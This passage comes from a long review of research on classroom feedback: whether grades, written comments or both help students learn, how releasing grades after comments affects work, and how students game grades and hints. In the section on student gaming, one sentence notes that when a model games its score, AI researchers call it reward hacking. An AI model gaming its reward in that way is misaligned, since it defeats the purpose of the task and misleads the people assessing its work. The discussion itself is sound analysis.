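The best-known contrary result comes from a comprehensive school in South Wales. In *'They don't give us our marks'*, Smith and Gorard (2005) followed 104 Year 7 pupils, aged 11 and 12, whom the school had divided into four mixed-ability groups. For a year, one group received written feedback without marks, while the other three received the school's usual marks and minimal comments. After allowing for earlier attainment and background, they found that the group without marks had made substantially less progress.

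The pupils missed getting marks. According to *Axeing marks 'confusing'*, a 2005 Tes news report on the study, they were "gagging for their marks", and some added up their own correct answers in mathematics and vocabulary tests. Pupils also felt unable to discuss their progress with their parents, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *If you grade it, it's not formative assessment* (Didau, 2011).

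Two weeks after its report, Tes printed *Why we can get rid of marks*, a reply by Stobart (2005), the editor of the journal that had published the study. Stobart objected that the teachers had written things like "try and improve" and "very good", which would not help anyone learn, and blamed these comments rather than the principle of replacing marks with comments. One pupil had asked for marks "because comments don't tell us much."

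Stobart was right about the comments. Smith and Gorard themselves report that pupils often understood the feedback poorly, and that it seemed meant to protect self-esteem more than to explain what to do next. Since the other groups also got thin comments, the study compared marks and thin comments with thin comments alone. Pupils who lost their marks lost the most informative part of their feedback. Their falling behind fits Koenka and colleagues' finding that students who get grades achieve more than students who get no feedback.

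But the defence proves less than Stobart wanted. The school had set out to give better feedback than usual, and these were the comments its teachers wrote. A head teacher who abolishes marks will get the comments the staff actually write. And if supporters judge the comments only after seeing the results, they can blame any failure on bad comments, so no trial could count against the principle.

The study's more serious problem is that only one group, of 26 pupils, went without marks. Anything else unusual about that group, such as a disruptive pupil or a long-absent teacher, would look like an effect of the feedback. The pupils also knew that their friends in other groups were still getting marks, and may have resented it. Butler's 1988 experiment had four classes for each kind of feedback, and even that is a small number. Smith and Gorard urged caution because of the study's size. Their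 result is good evidence that removing grades can go wrong, but one group is too few to estimate reliably how often that happens.

*Teachers' use of research evidence in practice*, a later paper by See, Gorard and Siddiqui, describes the evidence as unclear on whether better feedback causes more learning, with many small studies and mixed results.

### Better comments on the same essays

If comment quality matters as much as Stobart supposed, improving the comments without changing the grading should make a difference. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 354 students in an introductory economics course at an American university. For each of two essays, students submitted a draft, received comments and handed in a revision.

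A teaching assistant wrote the comments on one of each student's two essays unaided and used FeedbackWriter for the other. The program uses a language model to suggest a comment for each item in the instructors' marking guide, and the teaching assistant could accept, edit or discard each suggestion. Half the students, chosen at random, received the AI-assisted comments on their first essay, and the other half received them on their second.

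Assisted comments ran to 286 words per essay, compared with 157 for unaided ones. Of the remarks that raised a problem or proposed a solution, 89% of the assisted ones gave the student something to act on, compared with 76% of the unaided ones. When one student confused a fall in demand with a fall in the quantity demanded, an unaided assistant just supplied the correct statement, while an assisted one asked for the difference between the two and suggested drawing a graph.

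Revisions were better after assisted comments than after ordinary ones, with an effect size of 0.50. Essays improved by an average of 23 percentage points from draft to revision after assisted comments and 17 after ordinary ones. Both groups saw a provisional grade on their drafts, so the absence of grades can't explain the difference. But the assisted comments were more numerous as well as better, and the trial can't separate the effects of number and quality.

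The size of the effect is also uncertain, because GPT-4o, a language model, scored the essays with the same procedure that FeedbackWriter used to judge them before suggesting comments. Any quirk in how the model applied the marking guide could have affected both the advice and the final scores. A human expert who checked 60 essays agreed with about 85% of GPT-4o's individual judgements, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out.

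After submitting their revisions, students took a test on the same economics, graded by people who didn't know which comments each student had received. The two groups did equally well. The analysis held the quality of the final draft constant, which might have hidden any learning that came from writing a better draft. But the reported coefficients suggest that any such effect was very small. Assisted comments raised the draft's score by about 5 percentage points, and each point on the draft was associated with only 0.09 of a point on the test, which implies a gain of less than half a point out of 100.

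Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision gives a student too little practice with each idea. If so, better comments might improve learning over a longer course. For now, the trial shows only that better comments produce better revisions.

### When whole systems change their grades

Natural experiments, in which a policy gives some students grades and not others, cover far more students than any classroom trial. Sweden is the best example. Its elementary schools stopped issuing written end-of-year report cards after a 1982 reform, but some municipalities stopped well before others. Sjögren (2010), in *Graded children*, compared people born between 1954 and 1974 according to whether they had received grades, allowing for trends in each municipality.

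There was some evidence that grades led girls to stay in education longer, but they had no significant average effect on boys. Children whose parents had only compulsory schooling were more likely to finish high school if they had received grades. Among sons of university graduates, by contrast, those who had received grades earned less as adults and were less likely to get a degree. Perhaps children from less educated families learned something about their chances from a good grade that other children learned at home.

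The comparison is only fair if education was changing in the same way in both kinds of municipality. Facchinello, who studied the same reform, found matching trends among later children who got no early grades in either kind. The short-run results are less favourable to grades. Swedish pupils of low measured ability who were graded in sixth grade did worse in seventh grade than similar pupils who weren't.

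Pupils still ranked themselves against their classmates without report cards. A student of a given ability tends to feel less capable in a class of strong students than in a class of weak ones. Fleischmann (2021) looked for this effect among 9,104 Swedish students from the 1970s, when grades followed a curve, and found it equally strong with and without grades. This is consistent with the behavior of the Welsh pupils who tallied their own correct answers.

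*Blissful Ignorance?* (Bandiera, Larcinese and Rasul, 2012) used an existing difference in policy between departments at a leading British university. Some told master's students their first exam results before the second round of assessment, while others withheld them until the end of the year. Among 7,738 students, knowing the first results raised later performance by 13% of a standard deviation. The gain came entirely from students who were new to the university and didn't yet know how it graded. It was largest for the most able and close to zero for the least able, but no group did worse.

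Even a comparison with classmates can help. Bandiera and colleagues cite a study by Azmat and Iriberri in which high-school students' grades rose by 5% after they saw the class average next to their own grades. The effect was strong for students at the bottom, the opposite of what Krampen saw with ranking comments. The results may differ because seeing an average is gentler than reading that one's achievement is very bad.

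None of these policies replaced grades with comments. The studies compare grades with no grades, or earlier results with later ones, so they test only the weaker half of the slogan, that grades do harm. They offer no general support for that claim, at least on achievement.

### Before citing "comments beat grades"

The comparison group is the first thing to look up. If every student received a grade, as in Page's classes, a good result for comments doesn't support removing grades. A study can't compare comments with grades if its comparison group received neither.

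The next check is whether the paper prints examples of the comments. Without them, readers can't tell whether students read "try and improve" or a page of specific advice. It is even better if someone who hasn't seen the results rates the comments, because nobody can then change the rating to fit the results.

Age and subject can change how well feedback works. Guskey reports a 2011 review by Kingston and Nash in which feedback from formative assessment (assessment used to guide further learning) had an average effect size of only 0.25. It worked better in language arts than in mathematics or science, and slightly better with younger children. The stakes matter too, because a ten-year-old doing puzzles can safely ignore a grade, while a master's student who needs a certain average can't.

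A study that stops measuring while students are still getting comments will miss any later fading of their effect, so it helps to check whether the researchers tested students again after the comments stopped. The last thing to check is whether students did better on a new task or only on revisions of the work the teacher had commented on.

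## Deciding whether to give the grade and the comment together

Many teachers who write comments must also give a grade, so they need to know whether the grade cancels the benefit of the comment. It seemed to in Butler's 1988 experiment, where children who got both did no better than children who got only a grade. Koenka and colleagues' meta-analysis also found no significant difference in achievement between grades with comments and grades alone. But as Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias point out, few studies had compared grades with comments against comments alone. Experiments since Butler's have made that comparison with college essays, laboratory reports and history assignments, and their results conflict.

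### A grade beside comments on a draft

In *Response to Assessment Feedback*, Lipnevich and Smith (2008) studied 464 students taking introductory psychology at two American universities. For the course, the students wrote a 500-word essay that used theories of motivation to explain why they kept doing something they didn't enjoy. A week later, they revised their essays.

About a third of the students got no detailed comments. Another third got comments that seemed to come from the instructor, and the rest got nearly identical comments that seemed to come from a computer. Both sets combined the output of an essay-scoring program with stock remarks about content, such as a request to discuss every component of drive reduction theory. Half of each group saw the draft's score out of 100, and half got a sentence of praise, such as "you made a very good start with this essay!"

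These are the average scores for the revised essays, adjusted for differences between the drafts.

| Comments | Grade hidden | Grade shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| Seemingly from a computer | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| Seemingly from the instructor | 82.7 | 79.6 |

Comments mattered far more than grades. They accounted for about 24% of the variation in final scores that the drafts and the other factors left unexplained, while showing a grade accounted for about 1%. (Lipnevich and Smith print 4% for the grade, which doesn't fit their own test statistic.)

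The instructor's comments raised scores by 8.1 points when students didn't see a grade and by 4.3 points when they did, so the grade removed nearly half the benefit of the comments. Dividing these gains by the published standard deviation of 5.1, which leaves out differences already present in the drafts, gives effect sizes of 1.6 and 0.8. Using the ordinary spread of draft scores instead gives about 1.0 and 0.5.

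Adding a grade reduced the benefit of the computer's comments much less, from 6.3 points to 5.1. If the grade only distracted students from the advice, it should have done so regardless of who they thought wrote the comments. Perhaps students took the instructor's grade more personally. Students who saw a grade reported more negative feelings before revising and less confidence afterwards, both with effect sizes of about 0.3. But Lipnevich and Smith found no sign that these reactions depended on who gave the grade, so mood doesn't fully explain the difference either.

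Seeing a grade lowered students' scores by about 2 points when they got no praise, but made almost no difference when they did. Among students who got no praise, those who saw a grade averaged 77.7 and those who didn't averaged 79.8, an effect size of 0.4. Among students who got praise, the averages were 79.3 with a grade and 79.1 without. These averages include students who got no comments, so they are only indirect evidence about giving a grade, a comment and praise together. Students who got praise also reported slightly less motivation after revising, and the best results came from the instructor's comments with neither praise nor a grade.

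The weakest quarter of students, whose drafts scored below 70, responded differently from the rest. A grade from the instructor lowered their average from 77.2 to 72.1. A grade from the computer raised it from 72.1 to 75.5, and a grade with no comments raised it from 64.2 to 67.9. Each average comes from only about 20 students, so the individual differences are uncertain. Still, a student with no other feedback may learn from a score of 60 that the essay needs more than minor edits.

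The draft's score came from a marking guide that the students could consult, whereas Butler's grades ranked children within a class. A grade can therefore do some harm without explicit ranking. But the students were revising an essay with the comments still on the screen, so the experiment can't show whether they wrote a better essay next time. (Lipnevich and Smith published a journal version in 2009, *Effects of Differential Feedback on Students' Examination Performance*, which reviews often cite. It isn't a second experiment.)

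### Whether students open the comments

Lipnevich and Smith showed the comments to every student assigned to receive them. In an ordinary course, students can look up the grade without reading the comments.

Paul Mensink and Karen King used the access logs of a university's online learning system to measure how often students opened their feedback files. *Effects of Temporary Mark Withholding on Academic Performance* (Kuepper-Tetzel and Gardner, 2021) summarizes their 2020 paper as covering 484 students and 1,462 assignments. Students opened 58% of the files when they could see the mark without opening them, and 83% when the mark was inside the file.

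Putting the mark inside the feedback file is "like grocery stores placing milk in the back, left corner," Mensink told Western News (2019), a university news service. Shoppers who came only for milk pick up other things on the way. Male students with low grades were the least likely to open their feedback. Putting the mark inside the file made male students over 27 times more likely to open it, but made little difference among female students. The figure of 27 must refer to odds, since multiplying any probability above 4% by 27 gives more than 100%.

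*Factors Affecting Students' Likelihood to Access Feedback* (Christiansen, Calvert and Morris, 2024) analysed nearly 300,000 submissions and likewise found that performance and gender were among the strongest predictors of whether students collected their feedback. Timing relative to the next assessment was another strong predictor.

Mensink and King compared assignments that already differed in where the mark appeared, and those assignments may have differed in other ways too. Opening a file also doesn't mean reading it, and some of the extra students presumably closed it once they found the mark. Even so, a single click seems to matter. In *It's time to place our students first, by putting feedback first*, Mensink contrasts these results with a custom-built system that showed marks and feedback together, where access reached 92%. If students neglect comments because the grade is available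 elsewhere, a teacher can fix that by putting the two together.

### Releasing the comments first

Teachers can also return the comments a few days before the grade. Kuepper-Tetzel and Gardner tried this with second-year psychology students at a Scottish university. After the students handed in a laboratory report, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either their comments or their grade first, and the other three days later. The students wrote a similar report the next semester.

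On a 20-point scale, the average for the 55 students who saw comments first rose from 12.0 to 14.5. The average for the 61 who saw the grade first rose from 13.3 to 14.0. The comments-first group improved by 1.8 points more, but it had also started 1.35 points lower. The order of feedback can't have caused that initial gap, because the students wrote their first reports before they received the feedback.

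Regression to the mean could explain some of the difference. A score depends partly on skill and partly on luck, such as whether the topic suits the student. If one group happens to get many low scorers, some of them will have had bad luck that they won't have again, so the group's average tends to rise even without help.

The published correlations and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how much the comments-first group would have caught up regardless of the order of feedback. They imply that a student who was one point ahead on the first report was, on average, only about half a point ahead on the second. A group that started 1.35 points behind would therefore normally finish about 0.65 points behind, catching up by 0.7 points. The comments-first group finished 0.4 points ahead, so the order of feedback could account for about 1.1 of the 1.8 points it gained on the other group.

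This calculation assumes that the starting gap arose by chance, but random assignment produces a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. Kuepper-Tetzel and Gardner also excluded 47 of the original 163 students for missing the deadline or having extensions, which may have unbalanced the groups. If the comments-first group had harsher markers for the first report, the fairest comparison would be between the second reports alone, where the 0.4-point difference could easily be chance.

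Kuepper-Tetzel and Gardner also considered whether students with low scores had worked harder to catch up. In both groups, students with lower first scores improved more (the correlations were −0.67 and −0.37). But regression to the mean also produces negative correlations, so these don't show that the students worked harder.

The comparison group is also a problem, because its students got their grades three days before their comments, an arrangement few teachers would choose. The experiment therefore compared two ways of separating the grade from the comments and did not test the usual practice of giving both at once.

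The second experiment fixed that. It compared 97 third-year students who got comments three days before grades with 90 students from the previous year who got both together. The comments-first group's average rose from 15.6 to 17.0 out of 23, while the earlier group's rose only from 15.2 to 15.3. Since the comments-first group started slightly ahead, regression to the mean would have reduced its gain relative to the earlier group's.

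But the two groups came from different years and had different teams of markers. A generous team in the second spring would have produced the same pattern. The split by ability doesn't rule this out. In the earlier year, students with high first marks scored lower on the second report and students with low ones improved, much as you would expect from regression to the mean. In the comments-first year, the strong students held steady and the weaker ones improved more than those in the earlier year, which would happen if either the delay or lenient marking had raised everyone's scores.

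Holding back the grade raised the share of students who viewed their comments to 95%, from 78% the year before. But viewing accounted for only about 7% of the effect on later reports, and that portion was not statistically significant. Kuepper-Tetzel and Gardner reasonably argue that a click is a poor measure of how carefully someone reads. The delay may have helped by getting students to read more closely, but their data don't show that.

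Students are divided about waiting for their grades. Jackson and Marks (2016), in *Improving the effectiveness of feedback by use of assessed reflections*, made master's students at the University of Glasgow write about 400 words on their feedback before seeing the grade. Only 57% favoured withholding grades, and some described frustration and anxiety. Coursework grades were higher than two years earlier, before either practice began, but the increase may be due to the written reflections, which Jackson and Marks introduced a year before they started withholding grades.

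### Contrary results from Toronto and Madrid

In Koenka's experiment at a girls' school in Toronto, comments raised students' interest in the work with or without a grade. Girls who got both also became more eager to master the material.

The same girls were the only ones to lose confidence in their ability to do well next time. In Ohio State's *Study wins prestigious award for EHE postdoctoral researcher*, Koenka suggests that so much feedback may have either overwhelmed them or corrected an inflated view of their ability. Koenka thinks teachers might avoid overwhelming students by giving comments before grades.

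The 13 classes were divided among four kinds of feedback, so each kind had only three or four classes, and one unusual class could have shifted a result. The questions also changed between surveys. Before the test, the girls answered questions about that test, and after getting feedback they answered questions about the next one. A rise in interest might partly reflect that change, though the change was the same for every group.

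Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias measured both students' feelings and the quality of their work. They followed 99 students, aged 13 to 17, in four history classes at a school in Madrid. Everyone got written comments on four tasks over about two months. Two classes saw their grades only on the first two tasks, and the other two classes saw theirs only on the last two. The students knew that their teachers were grading every task.

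On a baseline task where all students saw their grades, the two pairs of classes had averaged 5.9 and 5.8 out of 10. Their averages on the four tasks were as follows.

| Classes | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades shown, then hidden | 5.89 (shown) | 5.81 (shown) | 6.80 (hidden) | 6.73 (hidden) |
| Grades hidden, then shown | 6.37 (hidden) | 5.83 (hidden) | 5.40 (shown) | 6.86 (shown) |

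At the switch, the classes that had just stopped seeing their grades scored 1.4 points higher, an effect size of about 0.9, and reported better moods. By the next task the gap had closed, with the classes that now saw their grades very slightly ahead.

The timing rules out the most obvious explanation of the dip, that the grade distracted students from the comments. The teachers told students before each task whether they would see the grade. When the second pair of classes did task 3, they knew a grade was coming but hadn't yet received it, and the comments they had most recently read, on task 2, had come without one. The prospect of seeing a grade may have made them anxious, as Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias suggest. If so, the dip gives no reason to expect a score to interfere with a critique in model training.

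Task 4 is a better test of whether a grade stops students from using a comment, because by then one pair of classes had just received comments with grades and the other comments alone. The pair with grades averaged 6.86 and the pair without averaged 6.73. In Task 2, after only one round of different feedback, the averages were 5.81 with grades and 5.83 without. Neither result suggests that seeing a grade stopped students from using the comments.

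However, the comments may have had little benefit for the grades to cancel, since most were short corrections that carried little information. The study also had only two classes in each sequence. No class received grades throughout, so the study can't show how scores would have changed without a switch.

### Revising a draft and starting new work

In *Should You Show the Grade?*, a note for teachers, Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias (2026) try to reconcile the Madrid results with the earlier ones. They argue that a grade on a draft tends to distract students from the comments and can reduce how much they learn from them. They found that the grade made no lasting difference on finished work, where students can use the comments only in a new assignment.

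The distinction makes sense. A student with a draft can act on a comment straight away, so a few minutes spent brooding over a grade take time away from revising. But a student who has finished a history task must remember the advice until the next one, and may forget it with or without a grade.

But the evidence for this distinction is thinner than the note implies. The note cites two studies for the harm to drafts. Lipnevich and Smith's students did revise a draft, but Butler and Nisan's pupils did new puzzles and never got a grade and a comment together. Kuepper-Tetzel and Gardner found that delaying grades apparently improved new reports written a semester later, where we would expect little or no benefit if the distinction held. Time could instead explain why the findings conflict. Lipnevich and Smith measured a single revision immediately after students saw their grade, while the students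 in Madrid had another task in which to get used to the change.

Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias also write that the gains in their study depended on specific comments. But they didn't vary how specific the comments were, and they accept that they can't separate the effect of the comments from that of ordinary teaching. They are planning a larger replication in primary schools, secondary schools and universities. Randomly assigning students to revise a draft or start a new piece, with the grade shown or hidden in each case, would test the distinction directly.

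Jackson and Marks saw something similar in their first year of using reflections. Eleven students mostly repeated the markers' advice in their own words. Their grades rose clearly only on an assignment for which they had received comments on a draft. They could apply a suggestion to the assignment it was about but apparently not to the next one, and hiding the grade would not have solved that problem.

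### Choosing for a given piece of work

Leaving off the grade makes most sense for a draft that students will revise soon, as long as the comments are specific enough to work from. This removes a distraction, and students lose little because the final version will be graded. If the comments are likely to be vague or brief, the grade should stay. The Welsh pupils in Smith and Gorard's study lost useful information along with their marks, and in Lipnevich and Smith's experiment even a score alone seemed to help the weakest students when they had no comments. A teacher who has to grade a draft might add a sentence of honest encouragement.

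Holding the grade back for a while is worth trying on finished work that leads into a similar assignment. Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias suggest 24 hours, and Kuepper-Tetzel and Gardner used three days. The delay works best when students use it to do something, such as choosing one comment to act on in the next assignment. Some course platforms used to make the delay awkward to arrange, but *Rethinking the Order of Feedback*, a July 2026 notice from Liverpool John Moores University, describes a new setting that lets tutors release comments before grades. The teacher should explain the delay in advance and keep to it, because the worst results in Madrid came when students had just learned that the arrangement was changing.

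Giving both at once is reasonable when students need the grade for a decision, when waiting would make them anxious, or when no similar work follows. The grade should then be in the same file as the comments, preferably after them. The evidence counts most clearly against posting the grade on one page and the comments on another that students must click a link to reach.

A teacher can often check in the platform's records how many students opened their feedback, but if the file also contained the grade, they may have opened it only for that. Having to repeat a comment is a clearer sign that a student isn't using the feedback. Jackson and Marks began their study after noticing that some students got similar comments on one assignment after another and neither improved nor asked for help. The teacher can ask such a student what the last comment advised. If the student has no idea, they probably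 didn't read it, and delaying the grade might help. If they remember the advice but haven't followed it, they probably need a clearer explanation or a chance to practise.

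## Detecting gaming by students

A student who earns a higher grade, or does what a comment asks, may still have learned nothing. Students can game feedback by choosing easier work, producing whatever the grade counts, cheating, or doing as the teacher says without understanding why. (When a model games its score, AI researchers call it reward hacking.)

The fifteen-year-old with the history essay could switch to an easier question, copy a paragraph from a classmate, or add more dates if the marking scheme gives points for them. The student could also write "and this led to war" after each of the four causes because the teacher asked how they led to war. Any of these might raise the grade, but only copying breaks a rule. The student who adds the phrase may honestly think this is what explaining means.

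### Choosing easier work

In 1996 Cornell University's Faculty Senate voted to publish each course's median grade online and on transcripts. The policy was meant to encourage students to take strictly graded courses, since anyone reading the transcript could see that a B− was a good result there. *Students Question Median Grades*, a student newspaper article by Masci, dates the website to 1998 but the change to transcripts to 2008. In between, students could look up which courses had generous grading, while employers saw only the students' grades.

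Bar and Zussman (2005), in *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades*, analysed more than 800,000 course records from Cornell's College of Arts and Sciences. Before median grades went online, a course's most recent median had no detectable effect on how many students enrolled. Afterwards, a median one full grade higher, such as an A instead of a B, was associated with 18% higher enrolment. The web page listing the medians averaged 48 visits a day outside registration periods and 103 while students were choosing next semester's courses.

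The 18% applies to courses above introductory level that ran once a year. The effect became too small to distinguish from zero when Bar and Zussman added very small courses, whose medians Cornell didn't publish, and courses taught every semester, which are often compulsory.

A high median might also be a sign of good teaching, and Bar and Zussman say they can't rule this out. The strongest students' choices are some evidence against it. When a median rose by a full grade, the share of students with high scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, fell by 4.5 percentage points from an average of 35%. Good teaching should attract strong students too, but generous grading offers them little if they expect an A anyway. But the SAT data cover only the years after publication, so strong students may have made the same choices before then.

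Students' course choices can raise a university's average grade even if no teacher grades more generously. Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman (2009) attributed a significant share of the faster rise in Cornell's grades to these choices in *Grade Information and Grade Inflation*, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Grade Inflation Evidence from Two Policies* (2014). In December 2023 the Faculty Senate cited research on grade inflation when it voted to remove courses' median grades from transcripts, the Cornell Daily Sun (2024) reports. Cornell had already taken the medians off its website in 2011. But the 2009 study's data came from years when the medians were only on the website, so it can't show whether medians on transcripts have the same effect.

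Removing grades gives students less reason to avoid strict courses, but it may also give them less reason to work. In *Making the (Letter) Grade*, Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2024) studied Wellesley College, which made all courses pass/fail for first-semester students in 2014 while instructors kept recording letter grades. Students moved towards science and mathematics courses with lower grades. Their recorded grades fell by 0.13 points, or 23% of a standard deviation, and Butcher and colleagues concluded that the drop was consistent with declining effort. The students didn't take more science in later semesters.

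Avoiding a strict grader isn't always gaming. In *Equilibrium Grading Policies with Implications for Female Interest in STEM Courses*, Ahn, Arcidiacono and colleagues (2024) found that stricter grading in science, technology, engineering and mathematics reduced enrolment, especially among women. A student who gives up a subject they enjoy in order to protect a scholarship may be hurt more by that choice than anyone else.

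### Producing what the grade counts

In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Susan Harter let sixth-graders choose anagrams of different lengths. Children who expected a letter grade chose easier ones than children who thought they were playing a game. Choosing easier anagrams probably made the task less enjoyable for them. *Control of Level of Challenge and Its Effect On Task Persistence* (Kidd, 1985) describes Harter's related finding that children enjoyed anagrams more as they got harder, until they became very difficult.

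In Harter's experiment, the grade depended only on the number of anagrams solved, so choosing short ones was sensible. Researchers nevertheless often cite the result as evidence that grades make children avoid challenge. Pulfrey, Darnon and Butera (2013) varied the grading rule in *Autonomy and Task Performance*. They gave 122 Swiss seventh-graders eight anagrams, with two minutes for each, and let them choose the length of each one, from three to six letters. They told one group that the grade depended on the number solved and another that longer words earned more points. Both groups expected the grade to count towards their French average. The remaining pupils expected no grade.

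| What the grade counted | Average length chosen | Total letters in solved anagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Number solved | 3.63 | 23.1 |
| Number and length | 5.07 | 17.9 |
| No grade | 4.45 | 19.9 |

Pupils graded on the number of words they wrote chose easier words than ungraded pupils did, while those graded on the number of letters chose harder ones. The two graded groups differed by an effect size of about 2.8, far larger than almost any other in feedback research. Butler's finding about short words needed this test, which suggests that pupils follow the scoring rule whether it favors easier or harder words.

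The group graded on length had already done better on practice anagrams than the group graded on number, and better solvers tended to choose longer words. But a rough calculation from the published correlation suggests this accounts for only about 0.3 of the 1.4-letter difference.

Choosing long words didn't even earn pupils more points. Pupils graded on length earned 17.9 of a possible 48 points, well below the pass mark of 24. The pupils who had stuck mainly to short words would have earned 23.1 under the same rule, even though they started out weaker. If a teacher wants harder work and simply awards more points for it, pupils may choose more ambitious tasks but get worse results.

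The pupils who took the easy route were about as interested in the task as the ungraded pupils, and at least as willing to do more anagrams in their free time, so a teacher looking for boredom or resentment would not have noticed them.

A goal by itself may not be enough to make children choose easier work. In *The Effect of Level of Task Difficulty on Children's Intrinsic Motivation*, a study of fifth- and sixth-graders using educational software, instructions that stressed reaching a set goal did not lead children to pick easier tasks, contrary to the study's hypothesis.

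### Cheating and the wish to avoid failure

A student who cheats gets a grade for somebody else's work. *Achievement Motivation and Academic Dishonesty*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Krou, Fong and Hoff, found that cheating was less common among students who wanted to master the material and in classes that emphasised mastery, and more common among students who worked for outside rewards. These are correlations, so cheating may also make students lose interest in the subject. Research on cheating also relies heavily on what students admit to.

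Grades might encourage cheating by making students afraid of doing badly. Pulfrey, Buchs and Butera (2011), in *Why Grades Engender Performance-Avoidance Goals*, tested whether grades cause this fear in English classes at Swiss professional schools. In one experiment, teachers told 122 students in 12 classes to expect a grade, a comment or both on a listening exercise. Just before the exercise, the students rated how much they wanted to avoid performing poorly, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged 5.0 among those expecting only a comment, 5.6 among those expecting only a grade and 5.9 among those expecting both. The three groups hardly differed in how much they wanted to do better than others.

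In another experiment, the students had already received one round of feedback before they answered. The averages followed the same pattern, at 4.1 after a comment, 5.6 after a grade and 5.4 after both, though the experiment had only two classes for each kind of feedback. Adding a comment did little or nothing to calm students who were expecting a grade.

Pulfrey and colleagues did not test the second half of the idea, because they did not measure cheating and deliberately did not collect the students' results. Wanting to avoid a bad result can also make a student revise harder.

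Students gain less from copying when they receive only a comment, because the teacher's advice will be about someone else's writing. A student who badly wants the teacher's good opinion may still copy.

### Obeying the comment

In the 1982 article *Responding to Student Writing*, the writing researcher Nancy Sommers described a study of comments by 35 teachers at New York University and the University of Oklahoma. The comments tended to turn students' attention from what they wanted to say to what the teacher wanted. Students then made the changes the teacher had asked for, whether or not they saw a need for them.

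Some comments made this almost inevitable. Teachers would correct the wording of a sentence and, in the margin, ask the student to rethink the paragraph it was in. A student could fix every word without rethinking the paragraph. Many of the comments were general enough to fit any essay. Sommers had no comparison group, so the study can't show how often students behave like this or whether a grade would have made it worse.

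Students can follow a comment and appear to have learned from it when they haven't. In Butler's 1988 experiment, the children who found longer words when advised to had used the comment, but that doesn't show that they got better at word puzzles. Lu and colleagues' economics students wrote better revisions after better comments but then did no better on a test of the same ideas. This doesn't prove gaming, because they may have worked hard on those revisions, but a student who had only copied in the suggestions would have had the same results.

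Tutoring software makes the behaviour easier to see. Many programs offer a series of hints, each more explicit than the last, and the final hint gives the answer. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), by Ryan Baker, Albert Corbett and colleagues, reports on observations of 70 middle-school students using a mathematics tutor. Some students clicked through the hints until the answer appeared, or tried one answer after another until the program accepted one. This took up only about 3% of class time, but students who did it more tended to score lower on the final test (correlation −0.38). Chatting and other off-task behaviour had a much weaker link to test scores.

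That correlation remained after Baker and colleagues controlled for students' prior knowledge, though it may arise partly because students who already struggle click through more hints. Baker later found that students who abused hints on steps they found hard fell behind, while some others who abused hints learned as much as anyone, apparently because they did it on steps they had already mastered.

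AI tutors can write an explanation for any question, which gives students a much quicker way to get the answer. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students with only their books and notes, but 17% worse on an exam taken without the chatbot. A second version, which gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, improved practice results by 127%, but its users did only about as well on the exam as students who had practiced without AI.

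### What a grade or a comment leaves open

A grade gives students a result to aim for but not a method, so they can raise it in whatever way is easiest, such as taking a leniently graded course, using a three-letter word or copying a friend's answer. In a comment, the teacher recommends a method, such as explaining how one cause led to war, so a student who wants to please the teacher has fewer ways to pretend. But the student can still do exactly what the teacher recommends and nothing more.

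The better choice therefore depends on how well the teacher can specify the work. A grade is hard to game if the task can't be done without the skill, such as translating an unfamiliar passage in class. It is hard for students to follow a comment without learning from it if the comment asks for something the teacher hasn't already supplied. "Add a date here" takes one search, while "which of these causes could you remove without preventing the war?" takes some thought. Students who get both a grade and a comment might act on the comment only as far as doing so improves the grade.

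It is uncertain whether students game less with comments than with grades. A proper test would assign students to grades, comments or both, and record their choices, copying and performance on new work. Butler's 1988 experiment and Pulfrey, Buchs and Butera's experiments come close because they used all three kinds of feedback. But Butler's paper gives no word counts, and Pulfrey, Buchs and Butera measured what students wanted rather than what they did. The studies with the clearest evidence of gaming, at Cornell and in the anagram experiment, had no group that received comments.

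### Signs a teacher can check

The most useful check is a new task that needs the same skill. After the essay on the First World War, the teacher could ask for a page on the causes of a different war, with no comment to consult. If the student again lists causes without connecting them, the earlier improvement was probably limited to that essay. This doesn't prove gaming, since the student may have forgotten the advice or know less about the other war. The teacher can gauge how hard the new task is by also giving it to a few students who never received the comment.

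A teacher can use the revision to check whether a student is following comments only literally. If a fault occurs five times, the teacher can mark it once and say that it occurs elsewhere. A student who understands the comment should find at least some of the other cases. If the student changes only the marked sentence, they either didn't understand the comment or didn't look for other cases, and a short conversation will usually show which.

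If a student keeps choosing easy questions, the teacher can offer a similar but ungraded choice. Flink, Boggiano and Barrett (1990) explain that researchers measure children's choices after the pressure has gone to help separate a loss of interest from worry about grades. If the student now tries something harder, the grade was probably the reason for the easy choices, and changing the scoring might help. A student who still picks the easiest question may have lost interest or confidence, which new scoring rules won't fix.

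Tutoring software records how long a student spends on each hint. Opening three hints in four seconds is a warning sign of gaming, especially on a step the student has got wrong before. The next problem of the same type, with hints switched off, will show whether the student learned the step anyway.

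## Sorting the classroom findings by their cause

There are three explanations for why comments help students, and they predict different results when a teacher adds a grade or praise to a comment. Testing these predictions helps separate the classroom findings that could also hold for an AI model from those that apply only to human students.

### Three accounts of why comments help

According to cognitive evaluation theory, over which Butler disagreed with Ryan and Deci, grades do harm through the pressure they create. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, trace intrinsic motivation to the need to feel competent and the need to feel that one's actions are one's own choice. A grade can affect both, since an A shows a student that the essay was good but also gives the student a reason to write for A's. Deci and colleagues expect rewards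 for good work to lower interest on the whole, though less so when the reward signals excellence or the teacher doesn't pressure students with it. They expect praise to raise interest, unless the teacher uses it to steer students.

The same three psychologists had tested these predictions on 128 experiments in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). Rewards for performing well made people less willing to continue a task by choice (d = −0.28). Rewards for merely working on it reduced their willingness slightly more (d = −0.40), but positive feedback increased it.

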